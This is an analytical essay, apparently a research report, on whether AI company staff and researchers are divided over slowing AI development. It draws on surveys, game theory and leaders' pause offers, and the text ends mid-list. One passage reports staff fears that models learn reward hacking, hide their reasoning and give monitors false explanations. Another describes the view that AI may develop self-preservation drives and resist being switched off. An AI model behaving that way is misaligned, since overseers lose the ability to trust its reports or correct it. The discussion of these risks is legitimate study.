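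Most of the warnings came from people who had already signed the July statement, so adding these people to the 1,324 signers would count them twice. Coxon, Robinson, Hubinger and Marks are all on the launch-day list. So are Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI who said in September that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who was "worried that AI will kill us all".

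By autumn, some signers wanted more than they had asked for in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July request for tools, and by September he was hoping for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", The Business Times reports. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or he may have held this view all along and signed the milder text because it was the one available.

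*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, gives the fullest account of what staff were saying in private. It is based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies. When Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Six of the dozen said that some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Nine said that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the Hugging Face break-in to discuss what to do, and that many had agreed companies were building AI too fast.

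These reports are credible, and they describe requests for a pause, which the July statement did not contain. But an employee in a group chat about AI safety mostly hears from people who care about AI safety, so "we" may mean a few dozen colleagues. A reporter writing about alarm inside the companies will also look for alarmed people. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that staff had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too extreme. If so, the public warnings could understate the concern, although Leahy has an interest in making that claim.

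Resignations are an even rougher measure of opinion than signatures, because people with strong objections often stay. In the LessWrong discussion *Safety researchers should take public stance*, someone who works on AI capabilities at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". This person thought that stopping all progress in AI capabilities for several decades would be a substantial improvement, and would probably prefer to slow it by a factor of five to ten. They still believed their own work was probably good on balance. Very few people outside the companies want such a drastic slowdown, yet a count of resignations would not include this person.

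In September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed at AI companies to think about how to use their leverage. According to Reporter.gr, some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down.

### Doubts about unreleased models

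In late November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, was based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees questioned whether the companies' strongest models were too powerful to release, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the story, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

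They had two main technical worries. The first was about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for passing tests. A capable model can learn to win the reward by cheating and then get around other restrictions in the same way. The second was that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones sometimes produce false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. That would make the usual checks less reliable at a time when models are becoming more dangerous.

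Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to halt training. Only the last group was plainly asking for a slowdown.

Keeping a model inside the company could even speed up AI development. A company that doesn't sell access to its best model has more computing power left for its own research, and its rivals can't learn from the model. Participants in the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues gave both as reasons why companies might keep such models to themselves. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to do this with models capable of AI research. An employee who says that a model is too dangerous to release may therefore still be content for the company to use it to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

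The news story had more than two dozen sources, far more than many reports about AI companies. They are still a tiny share of the roughly 16,000 people who list Anthropic or OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn, and it isn't clear that every source worked at one of the companies. Their accounts can show that there was an argument about halting training and what people said in it, but not how staff would have voted.

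### Staff who oppose slowing down

Current employees who publicly argue against any slowdown are harder to find. The AI Daily Brief reports that some of the people who accused the July signers of virtue signalling worked in the industry, including at Google DeepMind. But people who made that accusation may still want AI to slow down. Some critics complained that the signers were asking the government to do what they could have done themselves.

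The clearest objections from staff are the partial ones already mentioned. For example, Moore insists on keeping the American lead, and an anonymous company researcher warned that fixed thresholds could block useful progress. Zuckerberg opposes tight controls much more firmly, but he runs Meta, so his opinion is poor evidence of what its engineers think.

The lack of public opposition to a slowdown is weak evidence that few staff oppose one. People who are happy with the present speed don't need a petition, because their companies are already moving at that speed, and people who decide not to resign rarely announce it. An Anthropic employee who thinks the worries are overblown would have to contradict the chief executive to say so publicly, in a year when reporters, politicians and many colleagues were treating those worries as urgent. Going by the same LinkedIn figures, about 25,000 people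 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have signed by August and didn't, and they may include thousands who would vote for a slowdown and thousands who would vote against it.

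## Whether the disagreement amounts to a split

Polarisation is a kind of disagreement in which opinion gathers in two opposed groups with few people between them. People can disagree without being polarised. Office workers' ideal room temperatures might range over ten degrees, but nobody would call the office split if most of them were close to 21°C.

Four tests help to distinguish a split from ordinary disagreement:

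- **Poles:** most answers lie towards two opposite ends, with few in the middle.
- **Packages:** a person's answers to different questions hang together, so that one answer predicts the others.
- **Groups:** the sides match groups that an outsider could identify, such as safety staff and capability staff.
- **Duration:** the same division lasts for years.

In 2023, published AI researchers' views on the pace of AI development did not cluster at two extremes. Their beliefs about AI's dangers are only loosely connected to one another, and researchers in companies and universities have similar opinions on most questions. There is too little data to tell whether the division lasts, and no survey seems to have looked for any of these signs of a split among staff at frontier AI companies.

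### Do answers about pace gather at two poles?

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues offered five answers about the ideal speed of global AI progress. If we score them from −2 for "much slower" to +2 for "much faster", the mean is about +0.15, slightly on the fast side of the current speed. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shows how spread out the answers are:

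| Pattern of answers | Variance |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the same answer | 0 |
| Half choose "somewhat slower" and half "somewhat faster" | 1 |
| The actual answers in 2023 | 1.3 |
| Equal numbers choose each of the five answers | 2 |
| Half choose "much slower" and half "much faster" | 4 |

For the 2023 figure, multiplying each squared score by the share of people who chose it and adding the results gives 4 × 0.048 + 1 × 0.299 + 1 × 0.228 + 4 × 0.156 = 1.343. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.021, leaves 1.32.

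The researchers were therefore far from forming two equal extreme camps, but a low variance doesn't rule out moderate camps. If half the field wanted somewhat slower progress and half wanted somewhat faster progress, the field would be completely divided, but the variance would be only 1.

The answers have a single peak, at "somewhat slower" with 29.9%, and the shares fall steadily from there to 15.6% for "much faster". The current speed and the two answers next to it account for 79.6% of respondents. The results don't show the dip in the middle that two opposing camps would produce. Because about 174 people chose the current speed and 147 chose "somewhat faster", chance variation could mask a small dip, but it is very unlikely to mask a large one.

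The UCL survey also found a sizable middle group. According to Tech Brew's figures, about as many respondents took no side on whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible as agreed that it should.

On a five-point scale, though, "somewhat slower" could mean a tenth slower to one person and half the speed to another. The scale had no option for stopping, so a researcher who wanted an indefinite ban had to give the same answer as one who wanted progress at a third of its current speed. It also didn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who would resign over the pace of AI counts the same as someone with a mild preference. If most of the strong feeling is at the two ends of the scale, the argument will feel far more polarised than the percentages suggest.

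Headlines don't always distinguish between kinds of disagreement. The Decoder described the 2023 survey as showing how "fragmented" the AI science community is. The word fairly describes a wide scatter of opinions, which is almost the opposite of a split into two solid blocks.

### Do researchers' beliefs come in packages?

If AI researchers were polarised, you could predict most of a researcher's opinions from one of them. Field reports something like this among 111 AI experts, who leaned towards one of two outlooks. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want more caution.

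*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI catastrophe and economic growth, cites Field as identifying "two polarized camps", one with a low p(doom) and one with a high p(doom). A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

This evidence is stronger than Field's. Field inferred the two outlooks from correlations between beliefs, and the diagram of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Height and weight are more closely correlated, yet people don't fall into two groups, one tall and heavy and the other short and light. Field doesn't report how many respondents held every belief in either cluster, or what probability they gave to catastrophe.

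The answers to Field's individual statements were not polarised either. Respondents rated them from 1 to 5, so we can compare the variances with those in the table above. The lowest was about 1.1, for the statement that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI. The highest was about 1.7, for the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Opinions on that statement were more spread out than opinions about pace, but less spread out than if equal numbers had chosen each answer.

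Field also asked how well respondents knew some standard ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Another was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

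Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. If so, part of the disagreement might disappear as more researchers read them. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which would also produce a link between familiarity and concern. People can also reach the arguments' conclusions without knowing the jargon. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, while only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

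A small experiment in the same survey could have helped to settle this. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past it, about 22 for each text if they were evenly divided. An experiment of that size could easily miss a moderate effect.

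Larger surveys show that many people hold beliefs from both packages. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good results were more likely than bad ones from machines able to outperform people at every task. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A researcher who expects AI to go well but sees a 5% chance of disaster could reasonably favor almost any speed of development.

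Bao and colleagues found similarly mixed attitude profiles, with only about 30% of AI scientists clearly positive or clearly sceptical. These results may be out of date. The data could predate ChatGPT, because Bao had already covered the subject in a July 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) looked more directly for beliefs that tend to go together. It analysed survey answers, collected in May and June 2022, from 327 researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It used a statistical method to find the combinations of answers that best account for the differences between people. The leading combination, roughly enthusiasm for making language models bigger, accounted for 11.7% of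 the variation. Another, which the paper calls "Concern about Fast Progress", accounted for 5.5%.

If the field had split into two ideological camps, we would expect one combination to account for much more than that. Michael and colleagues saw signs of an optimistic and a pessimistic position on language models, but concluded that individuals "cannot be cleanly split into these camps". They didn't ask how fast AI should progress, so their result is indirect evidence about researchers' views on pace.

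### Do the sides match identifiable groups?

The sharpest division between types of researcher appears in Field's survey, between safety researchers and everyone else. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks 1.6 on average, compared with 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. They rated the claim that people can always switch AI off 1.3, while the other two groups rated it nearly 3.

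These gaps are very large, but all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. The gap also depends on the subject. All three groups rejected the claim that safety work slows progress and wastes time, with averages of 2.1 for safety researchers, 2.3 for academics and 1.9 for industry.

The safety researchers in Field's survey were also more inclined than academics to think that existing methods can produce AGI (an average of 3.6 versus 2.4). So part of what looks like a clash of values may be a disagreement about how near the danger is. Two people could agree on how cautious to be with AGI and still want different speeds today because only one thinks current methods can produce it.

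None of this shows how safety and capability staff compare at a frontier AI company, because no survey seems to have separated them.

Researchers in companies and universities differ much less. In the 2023 survey, the median industry researcher gave a 12.75% chance to an extremely good outcome from machines that outperform people at everything, and the median academic gave 10%. The two groups had the same median for an extremely bad outcome. Michael and colleagues found a bigger gap on whether private firms have too much influence over NLP research, though majorities of both groups agreed, with 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry saying so. Working in industry had a correlation of −0.25 with agreement. No other link between a personal characteristic and an opinion in their survey was stronger, and opinions varied more within each group than between groups.

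We can't properly compare leaders with their staff, because surveys haven't covered the staff. The contrast between Anthropic and Meta over the July statement suggests that any gap would vary by company.

The widest gap with large samples on both sides is between researchers and the public. In October 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled US adults on the speed of AI development, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The researchers' answers from 2023 look very different:

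| Opinion | US adults, October 2026 | Published AI researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast, or slower progress would be better | 64% | 34.7% |
| The speed is about right | 27% | 26.9% |
| AI is developing too slowly, or faster progress would be better | 8% | 38.4% |

Even among Republicans, who were less worried than Democrats, about half said that AI was developing too fast.

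But the poll asked Americans to judge the present speed of AI development, while Grace and colleagues asked researchers for their ideal future speed. The surveys were also three years apart, which matters even more.

The dates could matter a lot. Suppose every researcher still wants the same absolute speed as in 2023, but AI progress has since become one step faster on the survey's scale. Everyone who chose "current speed" in 2023 would now want AI to slow down, and everyone who chose "somewhat faster" would be content with the current speed. The answers would then be 62% slower, 23% current speed and 16% faster, which is close to the public's answers. Nobody knows whether researchers' answers have moved like this, but the gap in the table could be much smaller today.

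Surveys that asked AI experts and the public the same questions at about the same time are more reliable. In 2024, McClain and colleagues found that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of US adults. They also found that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

People who expect to gain so much from AI have more reason to want it soon, so researchers and the public may really want different speeds. But they share some concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their UCL survey with a British government survey and found the same three harms at the top of both lists: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

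### Does the division last?

Asking researchers the same question repeatedly could show whether they are lastingly divided over pace, but the only published results from AI Impacts' question about pace are from 2023. On other subjects, answers to repeated questions have been more stable in some cases than in others. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that AI able to do nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in all three surveys was that the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Opinions about catastrophe changed more, with the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome falling from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

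The average opinion could stay the same even if individuals changed their minds, for example if half the optimists became pessimists and an equal number of pessimists became optimists. Detecting such changes requires surveying the same people again.

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues again contacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, and they reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 responses and could match 49 to the same person's earlier answers. In 2016, these 49 people as a group had given a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2062. In 2019, they gave 2076 instead. Researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that the same method produces for the whole 2016 sample.

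Comparing two separate samples suggested that opinion had not changed, but the people who answered twice had moved their forecast back by 14 years. That shift was not statistically significant, and with only 49 people it may have been chance. The study also asked for forecasts and views on AI's effects, not preferred speeds, so it can't show whether someone who wanted slower AI in 2016 still wanted it in 2019. It is now mainly useful as a model for a better study. AI Impacts could ask the 646 people who chose a speed in 2023 to choose again, which would show whether the events of 2026 had made their views more or less alike.

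### How well researchers know one another's opinions

Researchers may also misjudge how divided they are. Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements, then asked them to guess what percentage of NLP researchers would agree. Some of the guesses were far out:

| Statement | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
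| Better data and more accurate models can solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| Language models could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

On the first three statements, the average guess implied an evenly divided field, but a large majority was on one side. The mistake about scaling was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues think that public discussion of ever-larger models may have made enthusiasm for scaling seem more common than it was.

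The average guess could be close to 50% even if nobody believed that the field was split, because respondents who had no idea would probably guess near the middle, and enough such guesses would pull the average there. The guesses about scaling also varied widely, so many respondents must have expected an uneven division. Either way, they didn't know that most of their colleagues agreed.

Researchers are sometimes right that their field is divided. Survey respondents expected opinion on AGI to be split, and their guesses were fairly accurate, with 58% agreeing that AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers. However, the survey had no neutral option, so people with hardly any preference had to take a side. The answers therefore can't show whether a large group was undecided.

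The sample was also small and self-selected. It included about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. This could have made respondents worse at judging the field if the most vocal people on Twitter were unrepresentative of it. Only 18% of respondents posted there regularly, while 58% followed the discussion but seldom posted.

Neither this survey nor the 2023 one asked researchers how fast they thought their colleagues wanted AI to progress. Grace and colleagues did ask how much respondents thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Only 10% said "a lot", although the forecasts varied enormously, so researchers may have underestimated their disagreement on that question.

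### The case that prominent voices exaggerate the split

Journalists and academics can make a field with many moderates look polarised by their choice of experts to quote. To illustrate the range of p(doom) estimates, *The Economics of p(doom)* names five well-known people, none of whom is between 0% and about 50%. Yann LeCun is at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano are at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy are close to 100%.

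Most researchers are in that gap. In the 2023 survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and only about one in ten respondents gave 25% or more. Four of the five famous estimates are therefore higher than those of roughly nine in ten researchers. The economists reasonably chose these people to show the full range, but a televised debate between two of them would give viewers a very poor idea of what most researchers think.

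O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole debate. They say a few powerful voices dominate it and draw attention to extreme promises and threats, while researchers have a broader and more complicated range of hopes and fears. They are right about the range, but diverse opinions are not necessarily moderate ones, and their question about respondents' single greatest worry can't show how strongly anyone felt about the pace of AI development.

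The 2023 answers also suggest that neither those who wanted slower development nor those who wanted faster development could have won a vote. If each researcher had voted for the option closer to their own ideal, the current speed would have beaten "somewhat slower" by 65% to 35% and "somewhat faster" by 62% to 38%. Those margins would be unlikely in a field with two large camps and few people between them.

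### The case that the split is real

Almost three quarters of those respondents wanted the pace of AI progress to change, but they disagreed about the direction. There is only one global pace, so it can't match every researcher's preference. Small differences of opinion can also lead to opposite decisions. Only the current speed separates "slightly slower" from "slightly faster" on the survey's scale, but researchers who chose those two answers might vote differently on a law that delayed new models by six months.

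Field's two outlooks also differ on a basic question, which is whether people can keep control of AI systems. Slowing down mostly delays useful products if AI systems are tools that people can always switch off, but going faster could be disastrous if they are likely to resist control. Two people who disagree about this can't settle it by choosing a speed halfway between their preferences, because each would think the compromise rested on a mistake about what AI is. The correlations show that this difference is real, even if few researchers hold either outlook in its pure form.

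Surveys may also miss some of the people with the strongest opinions. Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 survey, Scientific American reported, and others may have done the same. A few hundred determined people on each side could matter more than thousands of moderates if they run companies, advise governments or train the most capable models. A split between them would barely show up in surveys of published researchers.

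The strongest argument for a split is that the events of 2026 could have polarised researchers since the last published survey on pace. Faster progress alone would probably not polarise them, because it would push everyone's answers towards "slower". An event could if people interpreted it in opposite ways, as Amodei and LeCun did with the break-in at Hugging Face. If ordinary researchers reacted in the same two ways, some who were content with the pace in 2023 would now want AI to slow down, and others would be more convinced than before that the fears are exaggerated.

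## Competition as a reason to keep going

A researcher can want AI development to slow down worldwide and still help one company go faster, without contradicting themselves. A company chooses only its own pace, and its best choice may depend on what its rivals do. A small game with invented numbers illustrates this.

Two companies each decide whether to pace their work or to race. The payoffs cover everything a company cares about, including its own success and the risk of a catastrophe:

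| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pacing | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff from racing | 4 in one version, 2 in the other | 1 |

The two companies would rather slow down together than race each other. Whether they do depends on how much one company would gain by racing while the other slowed down.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or pace. If its rival paces, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is always better, so both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because even a company that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. Only enforcement helps, such as a fine for racing. A fine of 1.5 would reduce the payoff from racing to 2.5 if the rival paces and −0.5 if it races, so pacing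 would be the better choice in both cases.

Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner of a reckless race might lose control of its own AI. Each company's best reply is then to do what its rival does, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt. If the chance that the rival paces is p, pacing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pacing is better when p is above one half. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pace should pace (1.8 against 1.6), while one that puts the chance at 40% should race (1.2 against 1.4). Trust and verification are enough to get both companies to pace in this game, without fines.

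The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will slow down. If it has four rivals, each independently 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is 41%. If a single racing rival is enough to spoil the result, the company should race, even though it thinks each rival will probably slow down.

Verification can also help in the prisoner's dilemma if the companies play many rounds. A company that cheats gains 1 in the first round, but once its rival notices and starts racing too, it loses 2 in every later round. The threat of that loss deters cheating only if there are later rounds, and there might be none if a few months' lead in automated AI research were decisive.

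### Which game company staff describe

Signatories of the July 2026 statement said "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. Axios called this the classic prisoner's dilemma. But the signatories' description also fits a stag hunt, because in both games slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a company, and slowing down together is better than racing together. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down.

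Some staff seem to have an assurance game in mind. Jeff Klingner of Google, for example, hoped that people would coordinate once they knew that others also wanted to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing this would not change what people do. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors gave a bleaker account that is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

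Carlsmith thinks people assume the prisoner's dilemma too readily. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country gets there first, there is a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that it leads the new world order. If the rival gets there first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the two. If the rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and a bigger share of power may not be worth that.

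Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how bad you think the rival's victory would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your own country is worth 1, and the shared order is worth the midpoint between your country's and the rival's. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5. Holding back together is worth 0.9 times the midpoint, which is more than 0.5 if a world led by the rival is worth more than about 0.11 to you. So with Carlsmith's risks, only people who consider life under the rival almost as bad as extinction are in a prisoner's dilemma.

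He adds that a player who doesn't believe in the danger fits neither game, because that player would race whatever the others did and wouldn't want a joint slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg may be an example. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, he opposes an industry-wide slowdown because he thinks companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own AI agent, Muse, over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. Better verification wouldn't persuade someone with this view, although a law could bind his company.

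Nobody has measured the payoffs to companies of slowing down or continuing, and what companies say is weak evidence of them. A company in a prisoner's dilemma benefits if its rivals slow down, so it has as much reason to promise to slow down as a company that intends to keep that promise.

### The leaders' conditional offers

Anthropic made the clearest offer in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals did the same and it could verify this (reproduced in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). It also required a way to stop a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

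This is an almost pure case of conditional support, but Anthropic stated an expectation, not a commitment. Anthropic also risked little by saying it, since the means of verification didn't exist. Its reasons for not going first were that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front, and that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

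Dario Amodei's position changed during the year. At Davos in January, he said that "we can't" slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace (Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026)). By September he was writing that "we must". He proposed three steps. The first was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, the second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and the third was to negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down, and that the steps that would slow it down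 depend on other people.

The plan includes a remedy for each game. Evaluators inside every company would provide the verification needed in an assurance game. For a prisoner's dilemma, Amodei wants to regulate all American frontier AI companies because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

His rivals answered within hours, but they agreed with the general aim more than with the plan:

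- **Sam Altman** agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.
- **Elon Musk** wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, as Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports.
- **Demis Hassabis** said that the direction was correct but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. He linked it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test frontier models.

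Hassabis had said in January that getting AI's place in society right would require slower progress, which would take "some coordination". His reply was consistent with that view. Musk's three-word reply is compatible with almost any policy. None of these replies included a promise to train models more slowly.

The companies have slowed down on their own to some extent, which is better evidence than their endorsements. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.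 Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days absurdly inadequate. If six more generations of models would lead to a critical level of capability, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks. The criticism is fair if the aim is to make the transition to that level safe. But these measures show that a leading company can pace alone for a few weeks without disaster, so a payoff of 0 is too low for short delays. They don't show what would happen if one company paced alone for a year.

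### How long a joint slowdown would be worth having

In the game, pacing together is assumed to be better than racing together. Carlsmith examines this assumption, starting with an ideal case in which everyone slows down and then resumes at the right time, and the only downside is delay.

If safe superintelligence would save lives, some people could die because it was delayed. Carlsmith uses 0.75% as the average yearly chance that a person alive today dies, and 0.1% as the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, when the aim is to keep people alive today from dying, or 0.1 percentage points, when the aim is to prevent existential catastrophe.

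For example, suppose that the risk starts at 10% and that each year of safety research removes a fifth of what remains. The first year reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, the fifth by about 0.8 and the sixth by less than 0.7. Someone who cares only about people alive today should stop waiting after five years, while someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation should wait for 14. The starting risk and the rate of improvement are made up, but they illustrate Carlsmith's point, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it is at the start.

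Carlsmith concludes that an ideal slowdown would probably be worth at least a few years of delay, and perhaps many more if future generations are given a lot of weight. He criticises advocates who would pause AI development until someone formally proved it safe, because other risks would continue in the meantime and could even grow, for instance if existing AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

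Real slowdowns carry other risks besides concentrating power. A clumsy attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and progress held back for years might arrive all at once in a society that had not adapted to it. Some countries might refuse to join, or cheat. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about treaties, and he prefers checks before each new level of capability to a single long pause.

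Someone can take the danger very seriously and still reasonably reject a particular slowdown. Competition is only one possible reason for doing so, so it is hard to tell from a researcher's opposition to a treaty whether they would slow down if rivals did.

### Whether China would stop

Scott Bessent's objection that the Chinese won't pause is an argument only against stopping alone. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "whoever wins AI wins", which is more of an obstacle to a joint slowdown. If winning is that valuable, even a trustworthy agreement looks like a bad deal. In the two-company game, the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 towards 4. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) describes a similar result in a formal model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, where a bigger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations in which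 any agreement is rational.

The advantage may not be so large. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in model quality would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Answering that question requires specifying which capabilities count and how long the lead must last.

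The United States might keep its lead even if it slowed down moderately. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. They learn from American models' outputs and copy methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow, so they should slow somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or automated research would shrink their lead considerably but probably not eliminate it. Because the estimate is for limited measures, it gives little reason to think the lead would survive an American halt lasting several years.

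An agreement might also appeal to Chinese companies more than Americans expect. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a few weeks' delay hurts a company less when it is behind, particularly if the agreement leaves it room to catch up. The post compares this with the SALT talks on nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union entered slightly behind in delivery systems. Accepting a small American advantage was better for the Soviets than an unlimited race that they might lose badly.

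Amodei also cites SALT as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. But The New Indian Express observes that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators working inside a company could tell the difference, but a government that saw AI as a military asset might never let them in. Carlsmith sees more promise in controlling computer chips, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of them and their supply chain is very specialised.

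There is little public evidence of what Chinese AI researchers want. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American hegemony. The plan included tighter chip controls on China, and the newspaper's view isn't evidence of what engineers at DeepSeek want. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described Anthropic's June offer much more neutrally. It accurately summarised the strict conditions and Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would achieve much less, but took no position on the pace of AI development.

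AI Impacts invited researchers in Asia to its 2023 survey, but the published results don't give their preferred pace separately. Silence from staff at Chinese companies is also hard to interpret, because organising may bring government scrutiny and put more than their jobs at risk. There has been some cooperation between governments. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is far from a slowdown, but a small agreement like this might make a larger one less risky.

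### "If we stop, someone worse will lead"

Staff and executives often justify their work with some version of this argument. It needs four premises:

1. If we slow down, our rivals will carry on.
2. They will then overtake us.
3. They would be more dangerous in the lead than we are.
4. Our presence at the front does more good than our racing does harm.

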